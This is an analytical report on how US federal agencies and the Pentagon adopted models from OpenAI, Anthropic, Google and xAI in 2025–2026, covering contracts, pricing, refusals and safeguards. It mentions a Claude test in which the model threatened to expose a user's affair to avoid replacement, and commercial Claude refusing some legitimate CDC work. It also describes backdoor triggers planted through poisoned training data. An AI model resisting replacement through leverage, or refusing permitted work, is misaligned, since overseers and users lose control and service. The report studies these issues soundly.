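Agencies would host ChatGPT Gov themselves on Azure, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025). This suited OpenAI, which was still seeking FedRAMP authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version it hosted itself. OpenAI counted more than 90,000 users at federal, state and local agencies since 2024, who had sent over 18 million messages. That averages about 200 messages each over roughly a year, so most users were probably trying ChatGPT out or using it occasionally.

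Google's broader offer, described in *Introducing ‘Gemini for Government’* (Dahut, 2025), combined Gemini models, search tools and ready-made agents. Agencies could also tune their own models on Google's cloud, so an agency might end up with a differently trained model, but it would have to do the tuning itself. A Google spokesperson told FedScoop that the package's individual features had FedRAMP High authorization. Google Cloud promises not to train its foundation models on customers' data.

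xAI (2025) offered Grok 4 and its other commercial tools immediately. It promised custom models for national security and scientific customers, engineers with security clearances, and models that would "soon" run on classified systems. Engadget's *xAI starts offering Grok to US government agencies* pointed out that the company had apologized only days earlier for Grok's turn toward antisemitism. Of the four launches, this one looks most like racing, since xAI was selling to the government so soon after a public failure. But xAI did not disclose what testing it had done, and there is no sign that it dropped a safeguard because of a rival.

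It is less clear whether later military products used modified models. In September 2026 the Pentagon introduced ChatGPT Mil, which it described as "tailored to warfighter needs." Fortune (2026) reported that the system would keep data within its own environment and not use it to train models. Those are features of a secure cloud, and they don't show that OpenAI retrained the model. xAI likewise advertised systems "specially designed" for military users at IL5 without explaining whether it had changed Grok.

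### How Claude Gov differs

The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners since March 2025, three months before the company announced it. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, described the models as "custom-built for our national security customers," according to Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). In its 2026 complaint, Anthropic called Claude Gov a "custom fine-tuned version" of Claude. Claude Gov therefore combined all three kinds of change: a classified network, looser contract terms and different training.

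The best-known difference is that Claude Gov refuses less often when handling classified information. It may be sensible for a commercial chatbot to decline to help with a document marked Secret, since the marking suggests a leak, but summarizing that document is ordinary work for a cleared analyst. Anthropic has not published its method, but a developer would usually correct such refusals by training the model on examples in which the right response is to help. According to Anthropic's complaint, Claude Gov is also less prone to refuse requests about military operations and threat analysis.

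When it announced the models, Anthropic also said they were better at languages and dialects that matter to national security, at understanding intelligence and defense documents, and at interpreting complex cybersecurity data. Public text is scarce in many dialects, so a commercial model may translate them poorly. An intelligence report may also use a phrase such as "moderate confidence" in a technical sense that a general reader would miss.

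Anthropic named no languages and gave no figures for refusals or accuracy, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvements were. Some evidence comes from a Pentagon official who considered Anthropic the most "ideological" of the labs but conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), the official described competing companies as "just behind" on specialized government applications.

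Claude Gov was probably a different product from the cheap package that Anthropic offered to all three branches of government in August 2025. The California court later identified the package as Claude Gov, but PYMNTS's *Google Offers Gemini to Government Workers for 47 Cents* called it "Claude for Government," and Anthropic had announced that only people working in classified environments could use Claude Gov.

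### The safeguards that remained

In its August 2026 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection on commercial Claude: the model's training, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and the usage policy.

Claude Gov has a much weaker version of the real-time safeguard. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor can't block a request or change the model's behavior. The court did not identify who reads the scores. An agency might use them to catch an employee misusing Claude, but Anthropic would not learn from them if the agency itself broke the rules. The usage policy does not replace the safeguard, because it is purely contractual on the Pentagon's systems.

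An agency could run a request-blocking filter on its own servers, even on a classified network, so Anthropic or its customers must have decided to do without one. The Pentagon had an understandable reason to want no filter. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, worried that the military would come to rely on a model and then find, in an urgent situation, that "we're prevented from using it." CBS News reported that officials had raised the example of responding to an intercontinental missile fired at the United States.

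The model's training was therefore the only layer that could stop a request in real time. This makes Anthropic's decision to reduce refusals more important and helps explain why Michael also objected to Claude's constitution, the document setting out the values Anthropic trains into the model. Fortune (2026) reported that he saw it as a way for the company to "impose on Americans their corporate laws." He had a point, because a soldier can't appeal a refusal during an emergency. But any developer has to decide when its model should refuse, so a model from another supplier would also reflect its developer's values.

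The Washington Times (2025) connected the launch to another concern, that Anthropic's products might inform on their users. The same day, Amodei had written about a test in which a Claude model was capable of threatening to expose a user's affair when the user planned to replace it. Anthropic had deliberately made the scenario extreme, and he stressed that nothing like this had happened in real use. The company said Claude Gov had undergone the same safety testing as its other models. Such testing may well detect a tendency to act against the user, but it would not necessarily measure how accurately Claude Gov assesses a secret report.

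### Refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The court did not describe these prompts. Claude probably refused them because a scientist who studies how a dangerous virus spreads may ask much the same question as someone who wants to use the virus as a weapon, and the model can't check who is asking.

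Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to resolve Claude's refusals and make it usable for the CDC's mission. The Trump administration later repeatedly cited the incident in the lawsuit over its treatment of Anthropic. The court found nothing to suggest that the CDC considered the refusals malicious or negligent, or was unhappy with how the company resolved them.

The CDC case is a good argument for adapting models to government work, though not necessarily for retraining them. Anthropic knew that its customer was a public health agency and could have relaxed a filter for that customer alone, without changing the model. The CDC's staff also noticed the refusals and could report them, whereas users may have no reason to complain when a model wrongly agrees to help.

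### The national laboratories

The government's research laboratories mostly used commercial products, even for sensitive work. Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, used ChatGPT Enterprise for scientific research. Its bioscience division was studying how scientists could safely use models such as GPT-4o in the laboratory. The Air Force Research Laboratory used commercial products for more modest purposes, including administration, basic coding and teaching staff about AI.

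In July 2025 Anthropic announced that Lawrence Livermore, the other main nuclear weapons design laboratory, would make Claude available to more than 10,000 scientists and other staff. The company described this as an expansion of access to Claude and did not link it to Claude Gov. Staff would use the model for research on nuclear deterrence, energy security and materials science. It isn't obvious where work on deterrence becomes weapons design, which Anthropic's general usage policy prohibits.

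These deployments also depended on the AI labs' standing with the government. After Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees both national laboratories, told its teams in March 2026 to pause work that used the company's AI.

### The technical case against commercial models

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argued that commercial models may be unfit for military intelligence and targeting, whatever a lab's policy allows. They thought policymakers had focused on the risk that AI would help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, and neglected how armies were already using it to watch people and select targets. Khlaaf and West had both criticized OpenAI's policy change in January 2024, and Whittaker works at Signal, which makes an encrypted messaging app.

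Khlaaf and colleagues' main security objection is that commercial models lack the traceability that buyers of military equipment normally expect, meaning a record of everything that went into a system and who handled it. AI companies train on huge amounts of text from the public web, where adversaries can also publish. If enough planted pages get into the training data, the model might learn a hidden habit, such as giving a false answer whenever a certain phrase appears. People paid to rate the model's answers could also skew its behavior, deliberately or by accident.

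They also warned that attacks developed against one model often work on others. This is a particular concern for Claude Gov because Anthropic built it from the same family of models it sells to the public. A foreign spy agency could search commercial Claude for weaknesses and then try them on the government version. It wouldn't need access to the classified network if it could get a doctored document into the material American analysts collect. Anthropic's further training might defeat some of these attacks, but nobody outside can check.

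Personal data is a less convincing reason to keep commercial models out of the military. Khlaaf and colleagues feared that details about private individuals in a model's training data could help an enemy identify targets. They cited Lavender and other Israeli systems, which they said had contributed to many civilian deaths in Gaza, but acknowledged that these were not general-purpose models. A foreign army can also query public models whether or not the Pentagon uses them, so this argument supports removing personal data from all commercial models.

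Khlaaf and colleagues suggested that governments assess whether they could build military models without basing them on commercial ones. They conceded that such models would still make mistakes and that attackers might extract information from them. The strongest case for commercial models is practical, because a model trained only on material whose origin the Pentagon could verify would be easier to trust but probably much worse at languages and general knowledge. AI companies argued that their work training large models on vast amounts of data could give the military new capabilities, according to Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* (2024).

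### Testing and human judgment as replies

The labs do not appear to have answered the paper directly. The closest thing to a reply is the testing that the California court described. Before the Pentagon approves a new Claude model for operations, its own testers and outside cloud providers conduct security tests and independent evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its responses with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations.

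Such tests are good at finding ordinary mistakes if the prompts resemble the job. They are much less likely to find a hidden trigger, because the testers would have to enter the right phrase by chance. Tests of other companies' models have the same weakness. The government conceded in the lawsuit that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Yale Journal on Regulation reported that appeals judges in a parallel case focused their questions on the same problem.

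Testing before deployment also can't show how well a model will perform later. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists drift, a decline in performance over time, among the main technical problems with military AI. The court found that a deployed Claude model is static and can't degrade by itself. But an unchanged model may become less accurate if, for example, an enemy adopts new code words or disguises its vehicles differently, so the Pentagon would need to keep testing it.

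Another possible reply is that people make the important decisions. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, which concedes part of the critics' case. But Khlaaf objected in a 2026 comment that arguments over companies' "red lines" and human oversight distract from the models' inaccuracy, which she put at "often" around 50%. A single figure is not very informative, since accuracy varies greatly by model and task. Her objection to relying on human oversight is stronger, because a wrong target suggestion can be fatal even when an officer has to approve it.

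Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) explains why an officer might miss the error. A targeting system can turn a complicated judgment into a number and produce results quickly, which pushes commanders toward the system's recommendation. The article therefore calls for tests of whether these systems suit the conditions in which people use them. Only the armed forces can properly test a classified system this way, because the lab doesn't know those conditions.

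### What a lab can verify

Before handing over a model, a lab can test it, for example by writing mock intelligence reports and measuring how often the model refuses to summarize them or gets the facts wrong. After deployment, the lab can no longer see how the model is used. Anthropic also told a federal appeals court that it had no "kill switch," according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). If an analyst used Claude Gov to compile files on thousands of Americans, Anthropic would have to learn of it from the agency, a contractor or a leak.

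Anthropic said that, apart from the dispute over its restrictions, government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. This is evidence that they liked the product, but it doesn't show whether they followed the rules, because an agency that was breaking them might be just as pleased.

An agency could share summaries of the monitor's risk scores without revealing the prompts, or let an independent inspector check a sample of conversations. One critic of the Palantir deal wanted Anthropic's own staff to do such reviews. The Pentagon would have legitimate objections, since a supplier that can read prompts may learn about current operations, and some forms of access could let it interfere with them. Limiting Anthropic's access makes it easier for the Pentagon to trust the system but harder for Anthropic to check how the Pentagon uses it.

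The government first argued in court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation, then argued instead that the company might supply a sabotaged update. The California court saw no basis for suspecting this. But in September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the defense secretary had reasonably judged Claude a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary. Anthropic can't patch Claude Gov like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before using. If Anthropic suspected misuse, it could refuse to supply the next one, but it would have no technical means of stopping the agency from using the model it already had.

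## The Pentagon's contracts with four labs, June and July 2025

On June 16, 2025, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract to develop prototype AI systems for warfighting and for its own administration. On July 14 it announced similar contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI. The four contracts had ceilings of $200 million each, or $800 million in all, but the Pentagon committed a total of only about $8 million when it signed them.

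Glenn Parham, a technical lead for generative AI at CDAO until March 2025, said work on the program began in October 2024, after Biden issued his national security memorandum and before Trump took office. His account appears in NBC News Clone's *Musk's xAI was a late addition*, an adaptation of an NBC News story. If Parham is right, Trump's politics don't explain why the program existed, though they may have affected who joined it.

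### What the Pentagon bought

In its July announcement, CDAO (2025) wrote that the companies would "develop agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas." In an agentic workflow, AI carries out some of the steps in a job. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* gives the example of planning a vacation, where generative AI can suggest an itinerary, while an agent could also book the hotel with your credit card. In an army, a chatbot might summarize the maintenance reports on a unit's trucks. An agent might also find a needed part in a warehouse, fill in the order and send it to an officer for approval. An agent's mistakes can do more damage because it may act on them before anyone notices.

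CDAO said it would use AI in warfighting, intelligence, business and information systems, but did not name a project. It probably hadn't chosen any. At this stage the Pentagon was paying more for the labs' engineers' time than for any finished product. It told NBC News that each company would first spend several weeks discussing the department's problems and working out which prototypes to attempt. An OpenAI spokesperson described the applications as "yet to be determined," according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*.

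OpenAI and the Pentagon emphasized different parts of the work. OpenAI (2025) wrote about "administrative operations," such as improving health care for service members and their families, making purchasing data easier to examine, and supporting cyber defense. An unnamed CDAO official told DefenseScoop that the office needed partners like OpenAI to "increase Joint Force lethality and enterprise efficiencies." OpenAI said its usage policies still applied and prohibited developing or using weapons. The statements are compatible because an agent that plans deliveries of fuel and shells makes a force more lethal without being a weapon.

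Anthropic promised prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data and help anticipating how adversaries might use AI. Google would supply AI agents, its own chips for training models, and access to its infrastructure in the contiguous United States, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*. GovConWire's *Elon Musk-backed xAI unveiled a suite of frontier AI products* reported that xAI planned to build custom applications for national security, health care and basic science, in addition to its custom models.

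More detail emerged in 2026, after The Intercept sued the government and obtained over 400 pages of contract documents. According to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), the stated purpose of the prototypes was to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making." All four contracts also provide for sharing data in both directions. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The stated purpose is broad enough to cover both such systems and a tool for scheduling truck repairs, and the government heavily redacted many of the documents. The documents are therefore better evidence of how closely the labs agreed to work with the military than of what the labs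 built.

### How a prototype agreement works

All four contracts are "other transaction" agreements for prototypes. The Pentagon can sign these without following the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most government purchases. Congress first allowed such agreements for DARPA's research in 1989, then extended them to the whole department and to production. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, explains that the two sides negotiate terms from a "blank sheet of paper."

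A company with a standard contract may have to set up an accounting system just for the government and may worry about who will own its inventions. GAO found that these burdens, along with the time the Pentagon takes to award a contract, put off companies that don't usually sell to the government. A prototype agreement can be quick because it can leave out terms that neither side needs. CDAO also had the authority to issue the awards itself. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made other transaction agreements the default for programs on the Pentagon's fast track for acquiring software.

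The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, the law behind these agreements, counts a new military use for a commercial product as a prototype, so a lab doesn't have to invent anything. One way to meet the law's conditions is to give a significant part of the work to a "nontraditional" defense contractor. According to HigherGov's *HQ08832590013*, an entry in a database of federal contracts, even Google's award met that condition. GAO's figures include Microsoft among nontraditional contractors, although the Pentagon committed $1.7 billion to it through other transaction agreements in fiscal years 2021 to 2024.

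If the Pentagon expects to spend more than $100 million on a prototype agreement, the head of the contracting office must state in writing that using one is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, the department must also notify Congress 30 days in advance. Each of the four labs' agreements was well below $500 million, though their combined ceiling was above it.

The most valuable part of the deal for a lab may be the chance to win a production contract afterwards. If the Pentagon chose the company competitively and the company completes its prototype, the department can award it a production contract without a new competition, even if the original request for proposals never mentioned production. A lab that won a place in 2025 therefore had an advantage over any lab that tried to enter later. OpenAI's spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the project was "structured to lead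 into a potential follow-on production agreement." For a production award expected to exceed $100 million, a senior official must find that using this method is essential to critical national security objectives, and must notify Congress. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials who can make that finding.

The government gives up some oversight in return for speed. GAO warned that prototype agreements can leave the Pentagon knowing less about a contractor's costs. GAO examined 18 weapons programs that had used these agreements, and ten planned to switch to standard contracts for production, which officials said helped reduce the risk of overpaying. The Pentagon committed more than $16 billion through prototype agreements in fiscal 2024 but didn't know how often they led to production.

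### The ceiling and the money committed

When the Department of Defense signed its contract with OpenAI, it committed only about 1% of the announced sum. The department's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists the agreement as having "a value of $200,000,000," with $1,999,998 obligated, or legally committed, at signing. The Pentagon could add up to $198 million more if it liked the early work, but it was not required to add anything.

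The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the same two figures for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC. AIQ Phase was evidently xAI's contracting entity, since CDAO named xAI as the fourth winner that day.

An agreement's ceiling can far exceed what the government spends. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement, worth up to $21.9 billion, for augmented-reality headsets, but later reduced the project's scale and value after hardware and software problems. GAO counted $1.7 billion for all of Microsoft's agreements of this type over four years, less than a tenth of the headset ceiling.

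OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan told DefenseScoop that the $200 million ceiling "reflects the Department's trust in OpenAI." The ceiling is weak evidence of trust, because the Pentagon set the same one for four companies with very different records.

### Why the Pentagon chose four suppliers

CDAO said that through the awards, the department would gain more experience with frontier AI and the companies would learn what the military needed. It called its approach to adopting AI "commercial-first." With several suppliers, the Pentagon can try different models on the same job and avoid depending on one company. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who described the aim as preventing "AI vendor lock," in which a customer can't easily leave a supplier.

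Michael made the same argument in September 2026, in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). He said the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model," regardless of its quarrel with Anthropic, because the leading model changes so often. His reasoning is sound, but he was speaking after the quarrel, and the Pentagon may not have been thinking this way in 2025.

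The four contracts did not quickly give the Pentagon four suppliers, because the models still needed security authorization. Parham said this had taken more than a year for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Having four suppliers also strengthened the Pentagon's bargaining position. If one lab insisted on a restriction, the department could turn to three competitors with which it already had agreements. That gave each lab a reason to be accommodating, and this kind of pressure can turn competition between suppliers into a race to loosen safeguards. But there is no public evidence that any of the four dropped a safeguard to win its 2025 award.

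### The award to xAI

xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" days before the July announcement. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had also joined the General Services Administration's list of approved suppliers, so any federal office could buy from it.

Parham said that nobody at CDAO had discussed the program with xAI by the time he left in March, and that the company's inclusion "kind of came out of nowhere." He said xAI was far behind the other labs because it had not gone through the government's authorization process. His account is credible for the months he was there, but he couldn't know what happened afterwards. CDAO did not answer NBC's written questions about why it had chosen xAI.

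HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*, the database entry for AIQ Phase, lists the award as competed but does not show how CDAO compared the applicants. If the selection wasn't really competitive, the Pentagon would have a weaker legal basis for later giving xAI a production contract without a new competition.

Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had worked as a White House adviser earlier that year. He may have influenced the decision to add xAI, or officials may have wanted to please him. But by July he was feuding with Trump, who had threatened his government contracts. Favoritism is therefore more plausible if officials added xAI in the spring, before the feud, but the date of their decision isn't public.

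Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called xAI's contract wrong and dangerous. In September Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Hegseth with objections that her office summarized in *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”* (2025). She thought Grok spread misinformation and lacked customary safety filters. She also feared that Musk had received "undue consideration" and that xAI could use data from the contract against its competitors. She asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, what xAI would do under it, and who would be accountable if Grok caused an operational or security failure.

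A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop only that the department answers members of Congress directly. xAI did not respond, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*. In July, the Pentagon had told NBC that several frontier models had produced questionable outputs during development, that it would manage the risks during the prototype process, and that these risks did not justify excluding xAI.

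This is a reasonable argument for testing Grok but a weaker one for treating xAI like the other three labs. A prototype agreement is for trying out unproven technology, and Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thought the department benefited from working with as many organizations as possible. But Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a prominent critic of AI, called Grok probably the least safe of these systems and noted that xAI did not release the safety reports that had become standard for leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently added safeguards because their models might soon help someone produce biological or chemical weapons, but xAI had not mentioned any such protection.

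The Pentagon's defense also depended on its ability to test the models. It had recently cut its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and experts questioned whether CDAO still employed anyone to work on responsible AI. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted by the AI Now Institute, accepted that experimental projects might not need a risk assessment, but she thought these contracts did because CDAO had said it would use the models for "critical national security challenges." Her objection applied to all four labs, but it was most serious for xAI, which had published the least about its own testing.

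Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth again in March 2026 about the use of Grok in classified systems. In the letter, which her office published, she cited researchers' estimate that Grok had produced more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children. She again asked how xAI had come to be included in the Pentagon's contracts.

### Executives in the Army Reserve

A few days before the OpenAI award, the company's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, joined the Army Reserve. He was to serve with other technology executives in Detachment 201, which DefenseScoop described as a new "Executive Innovation Corps."

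An executive who advises the Army part-time can help it avoid expensive mistakes with software, but he could also steer it toward his employer's products or learn its buying plans before competitors do. The timing looks bad for OpenAI, though it is weak evidence that Weil influenced the June award. CDAO, not the Army, made that award and had been planning the program for about eight months. Three of OpenAI's competitors received the same terms a month later.

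The risk is greater for later purchases. The Army runs a workspace through which combatant commands and senior Pentagon offices use commercial language models, so its choices affect how much business OpenAI gets. The Army could exclude Weil from any decision involving OpenAI or its competitors, which would resolve most of the conflict but also stop him from advising on the products he knows best.

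### Money spent and work delivered by late 2026

Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted the OpenAI award with large technology contracts that advertise huge sums but spread them over many years and guarantee only a small share. The Pentagon expected OpenAI to finish in July 2026, which suggested it might spend the money quickly, but it does not seem to have done so. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the database entry for OpenAI's contract, was last updated on March 31, 2026. By then, the recorded maximum value had risen by one dollar, and the Pentagon had extended the agreement to June 2027 but had still committed only about $2 million.

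OpenAI may have earned much more than this from the military, since that entry covers only one agreement and the armed forces can also buy its models through Microsoft. The Pentagon may also have added money after March. But there is no public sign that any of the four labs received close to $200 million under its prototype agreement.

The Pentagon got more use out of the labs' models than one would expect from these sums. Biddle reported that the prototypes became the basis of AI tools the department now uses across its classified networks. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a website where more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors could use commercial models for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was available first. ChatGPT and Grok followed on August 31, 2026, both cleared for IL5. The Pentagon dropped its plan to add Claude because of its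 dispute with Anthropic. It isn't clear how much of this work the 2025 contracts paid for.

The Pentagon also tried to change how OpenAI's model behaves. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes an amended contract with a clause calling for "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI said this was an early draft, that it had rejected the clause, and that the final version omitted it. But The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. A separate page, signed by both sides on February 6, shows that OpenAI agreed to some version of the amendment. Either way, the Pentagon evidently wanted a model that refused less often, as Claude Gov already did.

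Users' opinions of the results vary. Michael said that people using Palantir's Maven system liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both. He was defending the decision to remove Anthropic's products, and speed doesn't show that answers are correct. One official told Vincent that staff had to run their work through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly so they would learn to use it.

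Another official was less impressed, and could do in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home what took four hours on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to email or other software, or build agents with it. Access may differ between users, because CDAO staff had taught sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents that July. The Pentagon had signed the 2025 contracts to get agentic workflows, but more than a year later at least some of its staff were still using a chatbot.

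## AI for federal agencies at a dollar or less, 2025

In August and September 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI agreed to supply federal agencies with AI for a dollar or less. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, arranged the offers through its OneGov program. These were mainly for unclassified office work, but they could reach far more staff than the Pentagon's prototype agreements of that summer.

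GSA launched OneGov in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025). Before then, two departments buying the same software might each have negotiated their own price. Under OneGov, GSA negotiates for the government as a single customer, and any eligible agency can order on the agreed terms.

### The five offers

| Company and product | Announced | Price | Term | Who could use it |
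|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Enterprise | August 6 | $1 per agency | One year | Executive branch |
| Anthropic: Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | August 12 | $1 per agency | Up to one year | All three branches |
| Google: Gemini for Government | August 21 | $0.47 per agency | "Through 2026" | Federal agencies |
| Meta: Llama | September 22 | Free | None; already free to download | Federal agencies |
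| xAI: Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | September 25 | $0.42 per agency | 18 months, to March 2027 | Federal agencies |

OpenAI added 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models and training for staff, according to GSA (2025). Six days later, Anthropic matched the price and included Congress and the courts, though GSA noted that both would have to approve the offer and buy through their own contracts. Google's offer was due to end on September 30, 2026, the last day of the government's fiscal year, according to the reseller Carahsoft's page, *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov*.

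Meta gave up no sales, because anyone could already download Llama. Agencies still had to pay for computers to run it. GSA promoted xAI's offer as the cheapest and longest, but it cost an agency only 58 cents less than OpenAI's. No budget office would choose between models over that difference, so the companies were by then competing for attention.

The White House published its AI Action Plan two weeks before OpenAI's offer. FedScoop noted that the plan encouraged widespread federal use of AI, and GSA presented each deal as helping to carry out the plan. Michael Rigas, who was then running GSA, called the government's use of AI "critical to demonstrating we are the world's AI leader." Dario Amodei said Anthropic's offer would help "maintain our competitive advantage." Both were talking about the contest to adopt AI, where a cheap subscription helps, at least if staff find good uses for it.

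That July Trump also signed an order against "woke" AI. It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles," which roughly means the models should be truthful and politically neutral. The order gave the labs another reason to seek the administration's goodwill, because officials would judge whether the labs' models were neutral enough to buy.

### What one agency would pay

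Under the 2025 offer, an agency with 50,000 employees could pay $1 to give all of them ChatGPT for the year. The government's earlier contract price was $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that price, the agency would have paid $9.55 million.

When OpenAI's offer expired in 2026, GSA replaced it with a 50% discount on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An agency's bill now depends on how much its staff use the model. At a hypothetical agency, 45,000 employees each use $3 worth of tokens a month at full price, and 5,000 programmers and analysts who run AI agents each use $150 worth. The agency pays $5.31 million a year, half the full price of $10.62 million. If the heavy users double their use, the bill rises to $9.81 million, more than the old price for the entire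 staff. Such changes in use could make it hard for an agency to budget for its second year.

In September 2026, GSA put the savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion, for tools available to roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is about $400 per employee, or twice the old annual price of ChatGPT. GSA did not explain the calculation, but it probably compared the nominal prices with the earlier cost of buying several products for everyone with access. Few agencies would have bought all of those subscriptions at the earlier prices, so the real savings were probably much smaller.

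### Why sell below cost

At a dollar for a whole department, the labs were almost certainly losing money on any agency that made much use of their models. An AI lab has to pay for computing power each time its model answers a question, whereas a conventional software company can give away another copy of its product for almost nothing.

The labs had good commercial reasons to charge so little. Constellation Research's *Anthropic matches OpenAI $1 deal for US government* (2025) described the offers as a bet on profitable government contracts later. Staff who spend a year with ChatGPT learn which tasks it does well and how to phrase their requests, and they may not want to start again with another product. OpenAI's offer also included training, which would have made them more reluctant to switch.

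Integration makes switching harder still. Anthropic offered technical support for building Claude into agencies' work, and xAI provided dedicated engineers. If an agency connects a model to its records system, replacing the model means rewriting and retesting some of the software.

Security approvals can also carry over from one sale to the next. GSA's purchasing page, *Buy SI* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the agency's current term for AI), advises agencies to rely on authorizations other agencies have already granted. A lab that gets through one agency's review can therefore sell to the next more quickly. Having federal customers may also help a lab reassure banks and hospitals that its product is secure enough for them.

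The companies probably valued political goodwill too, especially xAI. Its deal came days after Trump and Musk publicly shook hands for the first time since their falling-out, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA announces deal with Musk’s xAI for heavily discounted access*. Fortune (2025) suggested that the agreement could reset their relationship. Altman said OpenAI was "delivering on President Trump's AI Action Plan," but executives often say such things in government press releases, so the remark is weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted.

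The companies were clearly competing on price, but the published terms don't show that any lab dropped a safeguard to make its offer, so the discounts are not evidence of racing.

### The objections and GSA's defense

The reasons for selling below cost are also reasons for the government to worry about lock-in. An agency that has retrained its staff and rebuilt its software around one model may accept a large price increase because leaving would cost even more. MeriTalk reported that GSA officials wanted to avoid "OEM creep," in which one manufacturer's products gradually spread through an agency's systems. GSA told Fortune that it kept the deals short to prevent one model from dominating.

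A short deal limits how long the government is committed to a supplier, but staff can still become dependent on the product, and the supplier can raise the price sooner. Using several suppliers, as the Pentagon did, was better protection, and an agency could try ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for less than three dollars in total. But the agency would benefit only if it compared them and kept its software easy to move between suppliers.

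More than 230 companies made a related argument in a July 2026 letter, quoted in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). They wrote that open-weight models, which can be downloaded, help users avoid dependence on a single provider. The signatories included Google and OpenAI, whose nominal-price offers were for closed models. An agency that had downloaded Llama, an open-weight model, could keep using that version whatever Meta later charged for a new one, but it would have to do more of the technical work itself.

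Smaller competitors could object on different grounds, since a startup that sells a document search tool to agencies can't easily compete with a general-purpose assistant that costs a dollar. But American antitrust law rarely prohibits low prices in themselves. A challenger usually has to show that the seller charged less than its costs and was likely to recover its losses later by raising prices. Because several rich companies offered similar models, no single lab could count on recovering its losses that way. Together, the labs could still drive out companies that couldn't afford to lose money for a year.

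Federal law generally bars agencies from accepting voluntary services, partly so that they don't come to rely on help that Congress never agreed to fund. A price of $1 makes the transaction a sale, which may explain why most of the companies charged anything at all. But an agency can still come to rely on a one-dollar product and then have to ask Congress for millions to keep it.

Low prices may also have weakened safety review, because an agency has much less reason to compare and test products before spending 42 cents than before spending $9.55 million. FedScoop reported that xAI's deal was delayed after controversies at the company, so officials may have had doubts about Grok before they approved it. GSA requires cloud suppliers to have FedRAMP authorization or be in the process of getting it, but that security review would not reveal whether a chatbot gives false or bigoted answers.

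GSA's main defense is that the offers were trials. Laura Stanton, the acting head of its purchasing service, said agencies had "wanted the ability to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition." This is reasonable, since an agency learns more from using a model for six months than from reading a sales proposal. GSA also advises agencies to begin with a small group of users and measure the results. But the offers covered entire workforces, and a trial is harder to end when an agency gives the product to everyone at once.

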